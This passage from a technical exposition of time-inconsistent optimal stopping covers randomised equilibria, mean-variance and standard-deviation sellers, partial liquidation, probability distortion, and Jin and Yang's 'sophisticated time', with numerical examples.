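| 38% | 0.207 | 0.215 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 55% | 0.207 | 0.300 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 0.204 | 0.525 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

As the higher rate falls towards 36.4 per cent, where the pure equilibrium exists again, the interval shrinks to a point and the push grows without limit. In the limit, stopping is certain, so the rule becomes the pure threshold of 0.207.

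### What the rule costs

Having an equilibrium does not make the partners much better off. The table compares the randomised rule with two pure thresholds, neither of which is a weak equilibrium.

| Running cost now | Threshold 0.20 | Randomised rule | Threshold 0.249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.470 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| 0.15 | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.019 |

The randomised rule has a slightly lower cost than the smooth-pasting threshold of 0.249. A promise to stop at 0.20 would reduce the cost further for selves with low running costs if it were binding, but otherwise the self at 0.20 would break it. Selves in the randomising interval gain nothing from the option to wait, like the farmer's low-state selves under her lottery.

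### How one person can randomise

The owner randomises to keep earlier selves indifferent, whereas a player in an ordinary game randomises so that an opponent cannot predict the next move. Unlike a coin toss, this randomisation cannot be done by one self alone. The self at a running cost of 0.25 sets a stopping rate, but the process spends no time exactly at 0.25, so that self alone stops with probability zero. Only neighbouring selves together produce a positive probability of stopping, which is why Christensen and Lindensjö describe the selves as choosing the rate jointly.

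The owner could also do all the randomising at the start. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024) loosely describes a randomised stopping time as a choice of a probability distribution over stopping times. The owner could have someone draw a random number and seal it in an envelope. A meter then adds the stopping rate, accumulated over time, to 6.5 times the local time at 0.207, and the project ends when the total reaches the sealed number.

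But the owner must not know in advance when the alarm will ring. If the running cost stayed at 0.25 and the owner knew that the alarm would ring in five years, the expected total cost of waiting for it would be about 1.19, and paying at once would be better. If the owner knew that it would ring in a month, the expected cost would be 0.996, and the owner would wait.

Randomised stopping is more naturally read as the result of random changes in the agent's preferences than as the use of a randomising device. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent whose liking for each option is subject to independent random shocks each period. With these shocks, a stationary equilibrium always exists. Each self almost always strictly prefers one option, so its choice is random only from the viewpoint of earlier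 selves, who cannot foresee the shocks.

We can apply this to the farmer who sold her field with probability 0.51 each year. Suppose her wish to be rid of the field varies from year to year, so that she strictly prefers to sell in some years and to wait in others. If the variations are small, the chance of a sale is close to 0.51. On this reading, the partners' stopping rate describes how often they expect some minor circumstance outside the model to make them stop.

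For two actual partners, the lottery can also be a compromise. At a running cost of 0.25, the patient partner would rather pay 1 now than face an expected cost of 1.20, while the impatient partner prefers an expected cost of 0.80 to paying now. The average of their expected costs is 1, the same as the cost of paying now.

### Whether the selves would follow the rate

Yuan (2024), in *Mean-field stopping problems*, recalls the general game-theoretic principle that a player in equilibrium randomises only between equally good options. As with the farmer's lottery, a self at 0.25 therefore loses nothing by following the prescribed rate of 0.95, but has no reason to prefer it to 0.5 or 2.

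If many selves departed from the equilibrium rate together, others would no longer be indifferent. Suppose no self stopped before the running cost reached 0.30. The self at 0.25 would then face an expected cost of 1.12 and would pay at once. If instead all selves from 0.207 upwards stopped immediately, the self at 0.25 would gain by waiting. These reactions counteract a joint departure in either direction, but they do not give any single self a reason to choose exactly the equilibrium rate.

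A self who controls more than an instant is also only approximately indifferent. If a self at 0.25 held off for a month and then returned to the rule, the expected cost would rise to about 1.00016. If it instead doubled the stopping rate for that month, the expected cost would fall to about 0.99985. Today's self wants later selves to stop sooner than they do because it gives the patient partner more weight when it considers the future.

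The saving shrinks with the square of the length of the departure, so it does not count under the weak definition. In *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time*, He and Jiang (2021) criticise weak equilibrium because such savings may still make an agent willing to depart from one. Here, however, the saving is less than 0.02 per cent of K, so the agent has little incentive to depart.

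### More than two discount rates

The explicit solution depends on having two discount rates. With three, the two equations for the randomising interval leave one of the three expected costs undetermined, so that cost and the stopping rate must be found together by solving differential equations. Generalised hyperbolic discounting mixes infinitely many rates. In these cases, the four conditions can still verify a candidate equilibrium, but they do not guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

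Christensen and Schultz developed a method that may lead to a more general result. They describe a randomised rule by a measure on the states, which determines how strongly local time at each state drives the alarm. An ordinary stopping rate gives a measure spread smoothly over the states, and a push adds a mass at a single point. To prove existence, they first let players stop only at finitely many states, where a standard fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. They then add more and more states and show that a limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the full game.

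Their theorem is about two exponential discounters who each prefer the other to stop first, not about one person's successive selves, but they hope to extend the technique to time-inconsistent problems. Some time-inconsistent problems with a penalty on risk have no equilibrium even when randomised stopping rules are allowed.

Existence is much easier to prove in discrete time with finitely many states. If payoffs are bounded and the discount function falls to zero, the value of waiting changes continuously with the stopping probabilities. The fixed-point theorem used to prove that finite games have equilibria then proves that a stationary randomised equilibrium exists, without any condition on impatience or on the sign of the payoffs. *Time-inconsistent mean-field stopping problems* (Yu and Yuan, 2023) proves existence, also for any discount function, in a harder discrete-time problem where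 a planner decides when to stop the members of a large population.

Yu and Yuan add a small reward for unpredictability, measured by entropy, then let that reward shrink to zero. The reward makes each self's best reply a single, smoothly varying probability. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues had used the same method for general decision problems with finitely many states, in discrete and continuous time. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) extends it to unbounded rewards and shows how to compute approximate equilibria of the original problem.

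Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use vanishing entropy in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* to prove that randomised equilibria exist for diffusions when the agent controls the drift. Their agent chooses from a bounded set of actions and never stops the process. The partners' equilibrium needs a stopping rate that grows without bound near 0.30 and a push at 0.207, so this theorem does not cover it.

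## Stopping with a penalty on risk

The partners could randomise because a self who is indifferent between stopping and waiting loses nothing by leaving the choice to chance. This holds for any agent who ranks plans by their average payoff. An agent who also dislikes the spread of possible outcomes does lose by randomising, and can be time-inconsistent even without discounting.

### A seller who dislikes spread

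Suppose the seller of a painting does not discount and values a plan at the mean of the sale price minus the standard deviation. Tomorrow the price will be 16 or 10, with equal chances. At 16 she will sell. At 10 she can sell or wait one more day, after which the price will be 16 or 8, again with equal chances.

| | Sell at 10 | Wait at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Valued today | 13 − 3 = 10 | 14 − 3.46 = 10.54 |
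| Valued tomorrow, at a price of 10 | 10 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

Today she wants to wait if the price turns out to be 10. When it does, she prefers to sell.

The reason is that today's variance is the average of tomorrow's variances plus the variance of tomorrow's averages. If she sells at 10, the first part is 0 and the second is 9, from the gap between 10 and 16. If she waits, the first part is 8 and the second falls to 4, because waiting at 10 brings 12 on average. Today's self counts that fall as a benefit, but tomorrow's self already knows the price is 10, so only the new risk matters to her.

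### Five prices and no rule

Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Time Consistent Stopping for the Mean-Standard Deviation Problem*, show that such a seller may have no equilibrium. In their example, the price can be 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10, and the penalty is one standard deviation. Prices of 0, 3 and 10 are permanent. The other two move as follows:

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 3 | To 6 | To 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
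| 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | – | 0.2 | – | – | 0.8 |

Only the selves at 1 and 6 have a decision to make, so there are four stationary pure rules. Suppose first that both selves sell. If the self at 1 waits instead, the next price has an average of 4.4 and a variance of 11.44, so waiting is worth 4.4 − 3.38 = 1.018. This beats selling for 1. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table:

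| Rule | Value of waiting at 1 | Value of waiting at 6 | Who departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 1 and 6 | 1.018 | 4.600 | The self at 1 waits |
| Sell only at 6 | 1.018 | 6.177 | The self at 6 waits |
| Sell at neither | 0.969 | 6.307 | The self at 1 sells |
| Sell only at 1 | 0.813 | 4.600 | The self at 6 sells |

Each departure leads to the rule in the next row, and the last leads back to the first, so repeated best replies cycle.

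The self at 6 wants to do what the self at 1 does. If the later self would sell after a fall back to 1, the risk of ending at such a low price makes waiting at 6 unattractive. If the later self would hold on at 1, the price ends at 5 on average, so the fall does less harm. The self at 1 wants to do the opposite of what the self at 6 does. If the self at 1 holds on, holding on at 6 too raises the average outcome from a starting price of 1 by 0.60, but it raises the standard deviation by 0.65.

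Nutz and Zhang's example without a stationary equilibrium had the same structure: one self wants to do what the other does, and the other wants to do the opposite. A rule that depends on the date works here too. If the painting starts at a price of 1 on date 0, the price can be 1 only on even dates and 6 only on odd ones. The selves can repeat a four-date pattern: sell at 1, wait at 6, wait at 1, sell at 6. Waiting is worth 0.967, 6.177, 1.018 and 4.600 on those dates, so each self does what the pattern requires.

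### Why a coin toss makes things worse

The farmer had no stationary pure equilibrium either, and a lottery gave her one. Here a lottery can't help. Suppose a self at price x sells with probability p and otherwise waits, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation that waiting brings. Then the outcome has

- mean px + (1 − p)m, and
- variance (1 − p)s² + p(1 − p)(m − x)².

The mean is just the average of the two means. But the standard deviation is at least √(1 − p) × s, which exceeds (1 − p)s whenever s is positive and p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The lottery is therefore worth less than

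px + (1 − p)(m − s),

which is the average of what selling and waiting are worth. One of the two must be better than the lottery.

The loss can be large. If the self at 6 sells, the self at 1 can get a value of 1 by selling or 1.018 by waiting. A fair coin toss between the two has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 2.93, so it is worth −0.23. The toss adds risk because selling brings a price of 1, while waiting brings 4.4 on average.

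The only exception would be a self for whom waiting was certain to bring exactly x. This can't happen at 1 or 6, since the price may leave either for good. Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that every stationary randomised equilibrium is pure, except for choices at permanent prices, which make no difference. The five-price problem has no pure equilibrium, so it has no stationary randomised equilibrium either. Their proof also covers a penalty on variance.

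In the example of the two middle states A and B, by contrast, the selves disagree about payoffs, but each still maximises an average. Christensen and Lindensjö find an equilibrium in which the self at A stops with probability 1/5 and the self at B with probability 3/5. Waiting is then worth 1 to each self, the same as stopping, so any lottery between the two is also worth 1.

### Selling in parts

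An investor with 10,000 shares can sell some now and some later, whereas a painting must be sold whole. Bayraktar and colleagues show that allowing such partial sales restores an equilibrium. A *liquidation strategy* specifies what fraction of the remaining holding to sell whenever the process is at a given price.

Selling half the holding looks like tossing a fair coin, and it has the same mean. The spread is different. If the self at 1 sells half and keeps half, the half already sold carries no risk, and the standard deviation is half of 3.38. The result is worth 1.009, exactly midway between 1 and 1.018, where the coin toss was worth −0.23. In general, selling a fraction z is worth

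zx + (1 − z)(m − s).

This is linear in z, so a self who is indifferent between selling everything and selling nothing is equally willing to sell any fraction in between.

For the five prices, this gives one equilibrium, which we can calculate from the two indifference conditions. The investor sells about 27 per cent of what remains on each visit to a price of 1 and about 13 per cent on each visit to 6. The proceeds from waiting at 1 then have a mean of 4.88 and a standard deviation of 3.88, and those from waiting at 6 have a mean of 8.77 and a standard deviation of 2.77. In both cases the mean minus the standard deviation equals the current price, so each self does no better with the option to wait than by selling everything immediately.

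The general theorem guarantees an equilibrium liquidation strategy if there are finitely many prices and the price eventually settles. Each self's best reply is to sell everything, to sell nothing or, if indifferent, to sell any fraction. The set of best replies is therefore always an interval, and the values that determine it change continuously with the strategy. The fixed-point theorem that gives mixed equilibria in finite games then applies.

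The theorem treats a self at a given price as the same player however much of the holding is left. That is reasonable when the penalty is on standard deviation, because halving the holding halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. But halving the holding cuts the variance to a quarter, so a penalty on variance matters less and less as the investor sells.

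In another of the paper's examples, the price starts at 1, and each period it falls to 0 for good with probability 0.2, rises to 2 for good with probability 0.4, or stays at 1. The penalty is a quarter of the variance. Waiting for the price to settle is worth 4/3 − 2/9 ≈ 1.111, which is more than selling for 1, and it is the only equilibrium for an indivisible asset. An investor who can sell in parts does better by selling a quarter immediately and the rest once the price settles, which is worth 1.125. So with a variance penalty, an equilibrium for an indivisible asset may stop being one when the asset becomes divisible, which never happens with a standard deviation penalty.

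Bayraktar and colleagues therefore regard the standard deviation as the better measure for an agent who sells in parts. They suggest that a proper treatment of variance would include the remaining share in the state. That would create infinitely many selves, and they leave the problem open.

### No agreement on the best equilibrium

Under log-subadditive discounting with non-negative payoffs, the selves could usually agree on a best equilibrium. With a penalty on risk, they may not. In one example the prices are 0, 11, 17 and 18, of which 0 and 18 are permanent, and the penalty is a tenth of the standard deviation. It has five equilibrium liquidation strategies, including these three:

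| Strategy | Value at 11 | Value at 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at 11 and at 17 | 11 | 17 |
| Hold at 11, sell everything at 17 | 11.152 | 17 |
| Sell a certain fraction at 11, hold at 17 | 11 | 17.021 |

The self at 11 prefers the second strategy and the self at 17 prefers the third, and no equilibrium gives both of them what they want. At least one equilibrium is always *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other equilibrium is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. The second and third strategies both qualify. (The value of 17.021 is also more than the self at 17 could get from any plan to sell everything at one time, the best of which is worth 17.002.)

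A best equilibrium need not be unique either. In an example with prices of 0, 1 and 4, selling everything at 1 and holding everything at 1 are both equilibria, and both give the self at that price a value of 1.

### Agents who dislike variance and agents who like it

*Time-inconsistent stopping, myopic adjustment & equilibrium stability* explains when randomising helps for a wider class of problems, in which the agent maximises

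E[f(X_τ)] + g(E[h(X_τ)]).

If g is a straight line, the formula is an ordinary average and the problem is time-consistent. A penalty of γ times the variance fits the formula with f(x) = −γx², h(x) = x and g(y) = y + γy², because the variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. Here g is strictly convex.

With finitely many states and a strictly convex g, for any randomised equilibrium there is a pure equilibrium with the same value, so if no pure rule is an equilibrium, no equilibrium exists. With a concave g, a self's best stopping probabilities form an interval, and the fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists, though it may have to be randomised.

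An agent who likes variance has a concave g. Suppose an asset is worth 2, and each period its price falls to 1 for good with probability one half. The agent wants to maximize the variance of the final price, which is largest when 2 and 1 are equally likely. Stopping at once or waiting forever gives no variance, so the agent uses a lottery for the spread it adds. In equilibrium, every self at 2 stops with probability 1/3, and the final price is 2 with probability one half.

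The same thing happens in continuous time. Christensen and Lindensjö study an agent who maximises the variance of a price that follows a geometric Brownian motion with average growth μ and volatility σ. They assume that 2μ + σ² is negative, because otherwise the variance would not vanish in the long run. No pure rule is an equilibrium, but a constant stopping rate of

|μ| × √(−(2μ + σ²)/σ²)

is. If the price falls by 10 per cent a year on average and σ² is 0.15, the rate is 0.058 a year. The standard deviation of the final price is then 63 per cent of the current price, which is also the average amount by which the price falls before the agent stops. The equality of these two numbers is exactly what makes each self indifferent about its own stopping rate.

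### A share with a variance penalty

Christensen and Lindensjö also study the opposite agent, who holds the same kind of asset but values the average price minus γ times the price's variance. If ξ = 2μ/σ² is between 0 and 1, the price tends to zero in the long run. An investor who waits for the price to rise from x to a target b therefore succeeds with probability (x/b)^(1−ξ) and otherwise ends up with nothing.

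They prove that equilibria with sufficiently smooth component values must satisfy smooth pasting. The value of waiting has a slope of (1 − ξ)(1 + γb) just below the threshold, and selling has a slope of 1, so the only candidate is

b = ξ/[γ(1 − ξ)].

As with the partners' costs, the average price itself has a kink at b, and only its combination with the variance is smooth.

The candidate is an equilibrium if 0 < μ ≤ σ²/4. If μ is between σ²/4 and σ²/2, no equilibrium exists, even if the selves can choose stopping rates. The table uses a volatility of 40 per cent and γ = 0.01.

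| Average growth | Candidate threshold | A price of half the threshold | Waiting there is worth | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 30 | 30.7 | Yes |
| 4% | 100 | 50 | 50 | Just |
| 6% | 300 | 150 | 132 | No |

In the last row, the investor at 150 reaches 300 with probability 0.84. The average outcome is 252, but the penalty for the chance of ending with nothing is 120, so the investor would rather sell. A lower threshold, such as 200, fails because the slopes don't match there, and the investor at 200 would gain by waiting a little longer.

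At 150, the investor would rather wait than sell if they could count on selling at 200, because waiting for 200 is worth 160. But at 200 they will want to hold out for a higher price, and they will do the same again at later prices, until the target is too distant to be worth waiting for at 150. The partners' project had a similar conflict, but here the self at the smooth-pasting threshold is willing to stop, while the selves who should wait for that threshold would rather stop earlier.

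Outside this range, the problem is simpler. If μ is zero or negative, selling at once is an equilibrium, since waiting adds risk without raising the average sale price. If μ is at least σ²/2, the price is certain to reach every higher target eventually, so without discounting, a seller who waits can get any higher price with no variance.

Christensen and Lindensjö point out that the candidate threshold is *dynamically optimal*, in Pedersen and Peskir's sense, for the whole range up to σ²/2. A rule is dynamically optimal if, whenever it prescribes selling, no other plan is better than selling. This does not require the selves below the threshold to be willing to wait for it, and the self at 150 is not willing to wait.

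### What happens when selves keep adjusting

Economists call Huang and Zhou's procedure of repeated best replies *myopic adjustment*, because each self assumes that the others will stay as they are. An equilibrium is stable if this adjustment restores it after a small disturbance.

*Time-inconsistent stopping, myopic adjustment & equilibrium stability* proves that every equilibrium is stable when g is strictly convex, as it is with a variance penalty. In equilibrium, each self strictly prefers either stopping or waiting, or is indifferent because both give the same expectations. A strict preference stays the same when the other selves change their behavior slightly, so a single round of best replies restores the equilibrium or an equivalent one.

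We therefore cannot infer from stability whether an equilibrium exists or is any good. In one of the paper's examples, the price starts at 1, and each period it has a one-half chance of rising to 2 and staying there. An investor who waits for the rise is certain to get 2. But suppose the investor values a plan at its mean minus three times its variance, and the next self will sell at either price. Waiting one period then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.75, and today's self sells for 1. Selling at once and waiting for 2 are both stable equilibria, and an investor who starts from the first and adjusts will never reach the second.

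If no equilibrium exists, the adjustment must cycle, because there are only finitely many pure rules. The paper's example has prices of 0.39, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.97. The price stays at 0.39 or 0.97 once it gets there, and from 0.52 or 0.70 it moves up or down one place with equal chances. The penalty is the variance itself. From any starting rule, the selves end up in the same kind of four-step cycle as in the five-price problem. The incentive to deviate can be tiny. At one step, the self at 0.70 switches from stopping to waiting because waiting is worth 0.7003.

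Randomised equilibria can be stable or unstable. In the example of the agent who likes variance, if later selves stop with probability p, the best reply is to stop with probability (1 − p)/2. Each round of best replies halves the distance to 1/3 and moves the probability to the other side of it, so the selves always return to 1/3. An unstable case arises when a price moves up or down by 1 with equal probability between 0, where it stays, and an upper limit M, from which it always moves down. The same agent then has an equilibrium in which only the self at M ever stops, with probability 1/(M + 1). Each round multiplies a small error in that probability by −(M − 1)/2. With M = 9, an error of 0.001 becomes −0.004 and then 0.016. The selves overreact to one another and move away from the equilibrium, although no self would gain by deviating from it on its own.

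### When the payoff depends on who is judging

With a penalty on risk, selves disagree about the same distribution of outcomes because they start from different places. In other problems, the current state changes the payoff function itself. Christensen and Lindensjö describe an option holder who is unsure whether the option is a call or a put. When the price is zero or above, the holder believes the option pays the price, and when the price is below zero, the holder believes it pays minus the price. The price follows a standard Brownian motion, and we can set the discount rate at 50 per cent a year.

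Without the other selves, each self would wait until the price was 1 away from zero on its own side. But the self at 0.5 knows that the price may fall to −1, where a later self will exercise the option and collect a payoff that the self at 0.5 believes is worthless. This makes waiting less valuable, so the selves lower their thresholds. Each reduction makes waiting riskier for selves on the other side, and the thresholds converge to an equilibrium in which the holder exercises when the price is about 0.96 away from zero.

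Their general method follows the same steps. It finds the states in which a naive agent would stop, treats the process as ending there, solves the problem again, adds any new stopping states and repeats. Under some regularity conditions, the limit is an equilibrium if every self who should wait under the final rule prefers following it to stopping. The example with states A and B fails the last condition. No naive self stops in either state, so the method ends with "never stop", which is worth nothing to the self at A.

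For one-sided problems, a single round can be enough. Suppose each self has its own ideal threshold, and the payoff satisfies conditions that make each self's own problem one-sided. Then stopping at a price x* is an equilibrium if selves at or above x* would already stop and selves below x* have ideal thresholds of at least x*.

### Distorted probabilities

Many people give too much weight to small chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose an investor treats a probability of 0.05 as 0.13, one of 0.1 as 0.19 and one of 0.5 as 0.42. A share has a 0.1 chance of reaching 50 and is otherwise worthless. At 50, the investor can sell or wait for an even chance of 110 or nothing. Today, the plan to sell at 50 is worth 0.19 × 50 = 9.5, and the plan to wait is worth 0.13 × 110 = 14.3, so the investor plans to wait. If the share does reach 50, waiting is worth only 0.42 × 110 = 46.2, so the investor sells.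 The plan changes because the probability of reaching 110 has risen from 0.05, which the investor overweights, to 0.5, which the investor underweights.

Huang and colleagues write the value of a plan as

∫₀^∞ w(P[U(X_τ) > y]) dy,

where U is the payoff and w turns true probabilities into distorted ones. For one-dimensional diffusions, they prove under mild conditions that repeated best replies lead from any starting rule to an equilibrium. The stopping region can only grow along the way. The result covers many kinds of time inconsistency, including the variance penalty. But it concerns mild equilibria, whose existence is trivial here, so its main use is to show which one a naive agent would reach by reasoning further.

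Ebert and Strack had earlier predicted that a naive gambler who distorts probabilities never stops under one set of assumptions. Under another, they predicted that a sophisticated gambler who considers only strategies with an upper and a lower limit never starts. Close to the upper limit, the sophisticated gambler is likely to win a little more but has a small chance of a large loss, and gives that chance too much weight. The gambler would therefore stop before reaching the limit, and never starts because earlier selves foresee this. Huang and colleagues find that, for other shapes of the weighting function w and other price processes, both kinds of gambler may start and then stop at a threshold.

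### Firms that ignore failure and leaders who make announcements

In Nutz and Zhang's conditional stopping problem, the firm values a plan at its average payoff over the outcomes without bankruptcy, which is a ratio of two expectations. Suppose its project will be worth 1 or 2 next year, with equal chances. If it is worth 2, the firm can sell or take a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise bankrupts it. Next year's self would then value selling at 2 and the gamble at 3, because it disregards bankruptcy. Today's self values the plan to sell at 1.5 and the plan to gamble at only 0.65/0.55 ≈ 1.18, because with the gamble, the project is worth only 1 in most of the outcomes without bankruptcy.

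The ratio of a lottery between two plans lies between the ratios of the two plans, so a firm that is indifferent between them loses nothing by randomising. But Nutz and Zhang proved existence without lotteries, using pure rules that depend on the date.

Time inconsistency can also come from a second player. In a *Stackelberg* stopping game, a leader announces a stopping rule and a follower then chooses the best reply. Suppose two shops share a street that can support only one. The leader gains 5 if her rival closes now, and the rival would close if he believed she would still be open next year, so she would like to announce that she will be. But if he stayed open anyway, she would lose 1 next year by staying open and nothing by closing, so she would close. The rival foresees this and stays open.

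If there is a last date, the follower breaks ties by a fixed rule, and each of the leader's selves announces only whether she will stop that year, then working backwards gives an equilibrium, because each self compares just two announcements. This can fail if the leader may announce probabilities. Suppose the follower stops only if the leader's chance of continuing is above one half, and the leader wants to keep that chance as low as she can while still making the follower stop. She needs the smallest number above one half, which does not exist, so, like the first self in Peleg and Yaari's example, she has no best choice. If the follower's chance of stopping rose gradually with the announced probability instead of jumping, each self would again have a best announcement.

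## A definition under which a solution always exists

Jin and Yang replace the usual equilibrium condition with one that some stopping time always satisfies, even in the examples that have no equilibrium in the usual sense. Their definition works in discrete time, continuous time or a mixture of the two, and the selves' preferences may change in any way. The main technical condition is that the agent learns nothing new in the instant after a date.

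### Cutting back the horizon

Suppose the agent must stop by some limit ρ, which may be a date, a random time such as "when the council rezones the field", or infinity. Let J(τ; t) be the value that the self at time t gives to stopping at τ. Jin and Yang define F(ρ) as the first time t before ρ at which

J(t; t) > J(τ; t) for every stopping time τ after t and up to ρ.

If there is no such time, F(ρ) = ρ. The self at F(ρ) would stop even if it could control everything afterwards, up to the limit. The agent will therefore never get past F(ρ), which can serve as the new limit.

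For the cask of whisky, the first limit is age three. The selves at ages zero and one would both rather sell at three than now, but the self at two prefers 300 now to 240, so F(3) = 2. With a limit of two, the self at one can no longer get 216 by waiting until three and prefers 200 now to 180, so F(2) = 1. With a limit of one, today's self prefers 150 now to 120, so F(1) = 0. The owner sells today, as under backward induction.

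The first cut always gives the naive agent's stopping time. Jin and Yang call the limits of repeated cutting *delimiting times*. They call a stopping time τ *approachable* if F(τ) = τ, which means there is no moment before τ when stopping immediately is strictly better than every later stopping time up to τ. Time zero is always approachable because no moment comes before it. Their solution, the *sophisticated time*, is the largest approachable time, which they prove is also the smallest delimiting time.

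### Why the two searches meet

The proof depends on F being monotone. A later limit ρ gives every self more alternatives to stopping immediately, so F(ρ) can become later but never earlier.

Let τ be the later of two approachable times. By monotonicity, F(τ) is at least as late as both, so F(τ) ≥ τ. Since F(τ) is never later than τ, F(τ) = τ and τ is approachable. The same reasoning shows that the limit of an increasing sequence of approachable times is approachable. Combining approachable times in these ways gives a largest one.

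Now we start from the other end, with the full horizon, and cut it back by repeatedly replacing the current limit ρ with F(ρ). If ρ is no earlier than some approachable time τ, then F(ρ) ≥ F(τ) = τ, so no cut goes past an approachable time. The cutting ends only when F(ρ) = ρ. The final limit is then approachable, so it is the largest approachable time.

There may be infinitely many cuts, with more to make after them, so "ends" needs a careful definition. Jin and Yang define the delimiting times as the smallest collection that contains the original horizon and is closed under F and under taking limits. They adapt an argument from Serge Lang's textbook *Algebra* to show that, of any two times in this collection, one is no later than the other.

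F can only move the limit earlier or leave it where it is. Best replies don't have this property, which is why Huang and Zhou's iteration could alternate forever in the farmer's problem.

### When infinitely many rounds are not enough

Jin and Yang give a deterministic example on the interval from 0 to 3 in which the cuts approach a limit that is not the solution. The important dates are 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, decreasing toward 1.

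- A self at date 2 or later wants to stop as soon as possible.
- A self between two neighbouring dates in the list, say from 3/2 up to 2, would most like to stop as late as possible after the upper date. If that is impossible, it wants to stop as soon as possible.
- A self at date 1 or earlier values a stop at a date τ after 1 at τ. It values a stop at or before 1 at 1 minus the distance between τ and ½.

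With a limit of 3, every self before 2 would rather stop at 3 than now, but the self at 2 wants to stop, so the first cut is at 2. This removes the late dates that the selves between 3/2 and 2 were waiting for. They now want to stop at once, so the second cut is at 3/2. The third is at 4/3, and the cuts continue towards 1 without reaching it.

But 1 is not approachable. When the limit is 1, the self at ½ gets a payoff of 1 by stopping and less by waiting. One more cut therefore moves the limit to ½. Every earlier self prefers waiting until ½ to stopping immediately, so the solution is ½.

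A jump in the preferences causes the problem. For the self at ½, stopping just after 1 is worth just over 1, but stopping at exactly 1 is worth only ½. After any finite number of cuts, this self can still hope for a stopping date just after 1, but not in the limit.

Jin and Yang prove that the ordinary sequence of cuts is enough if two conditions hold. First, when stopping times decrease to a limit, stopping at the limit must be worth at least as much as the limit of their values. Second, after each cut, every self before the new limit must have a plan that stops between the new limit and the old one and is at least as good as stopping immediately. The example meets the second condition but not the first.

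### Non-exponential discounting

Both conditions hold for a wide class of discounting problems in continuous time. Jin and Yang assume that

- the state is a diffusion, whose drift and noise may depend on the date;
- the reward is continuous and never negative;
- the discount function is log-subadditive;
- rare but enormous discounted rewards do not dominate the averages (formally, the discounted reward is uniformly integrable over stopping times).

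Under these assumptions, the limit of the cuts is the sophisticated time. To prove the condition on plans, Jin and Yang take a self before the next cut and choose the latest-stopping of its best plans up to the current limit. If this plan sometimes stopped before the next cut, the self at that moment would have a later plan at least as good as stopping. By log-subadditivity and non-negative rewards, the original self would also accept the extra delay, so the chosen plan would not be the latest of its best plans.

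The argument also gives the stronger result that every self before the sophisticated time considers it the best of all stopping times no later than it, so no self who should wait would rather stop.

Jin and Yang work out one example, in which the reward is a Brownian motion's distance from zero and discounting is hyperbolic. With δ(t) = 1/(1 + t), this is Huang and Nguyen-Huu's problem of when to sell a company, where repeated best replies led to a threshold of 0.92, whereas the best threshold is 0.95. A self at 0.93 would rather sell than wait until the naive threshold of 1, so its best reply is to sell. But it would rather wait until 0.94 than sell, so Jin and Yang's method does not cut the waiting region there and ends at a threshold of 0.95.

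In any mild equilibrium, each self who should wait finds following the rule at least as good as stopping. The rule's own stopping time is therefore approachable, so the sophisticated time can't be earlier than it. Under the assumptions above, and if the laws of motion do not depend on the date, the sophisticated time itself gives a mild equilibrium. This equilibrium then has the smallest stopping region and is therefore optimal, which explains the agreement noted above.

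For Markov chains, *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time* gives a procedure that starts from an empty stopping region and builds the same equilibrium in nearly the same way. In the paper's four-state example, Jin and Yang's cuts add the same states in the same order as this procedure does.

### A different answer on a finite horizon

When there is a last date, backward induction already gives a solution, but Jin and Yang's can differ from it. Let σ be the stopping time that results if today's self waits. Under backward induction, today's self stops if stopping now is better than σ. Jin and Yang's definition also requires stopping now to be better than every stopping time between now and σ. They consider it unnatural to leave these intermediate times out of the comparison. Their solution is never earlier than the one from backward induction.

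It can be much later. In one of their examples the dates run from 0 to 5. The selves at 4 and 5 want to stop as early as possible, and those at 1, 2 and 3 as late as possible. The self at 0 values the possible dates as follows:

| Stop at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the self at 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the self at 0 waits, the selves at 1, 2 and 3 will wait too, and the self at 4 will stop. Under backward induction, the self at 0 compares 4 from stopping immediately with 2 from waiting, so it stops. Under Jin and Yang's definition, it waits because stopping at date 1 would be worth 5. But the self at 1 will not stop, so the self at 0 gets 2.

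Jin and Yang accept that one needs a criterion to choose between the two solutions, and they propose *forward monotonicity*: extending the horizon should never make the agent stop earlier. Their solution satisfies it because a time that is approachable before one deadline remains approachable when the deadline moves back. Backward induction violates it in another of their examples:

| Last date | Backward induction stops at | Sophisticated time |
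|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The self at 1 most wants to stop at 2. If the last date is 4, the self at 2 does stop. If the last date is 5, the self at 2 prefers to wait until 5. That outcome is worth only 2 to the self at 1, who can get 4 by stopping at 1.

Forward monotonicity is natural for an agent whose preferences never change, since an extra date is only an extra opportunity. It is harder to defend here, because the extra date changes what the self at date 2 will do and so gives the self at date 1 a good reason to stop first. Under Jin and Yang's definition, the self at date 1 waits, hoping for a stop at date 2 that will no longer happen, and gets 2 instead of 4.

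The farmer with the steep discount function also violates forward monotonicity under backward induction, because her first decision alternates between waiting and selling as the deadline moves later. Under Jin and Yang's definition, she would hold the low-priced field until the deadline or rezoning, whichever comes first. Her first self values this plan at 1.26 with one year left, 0.83 with two and 0.64 with three.

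### The farmer's field without a deadline

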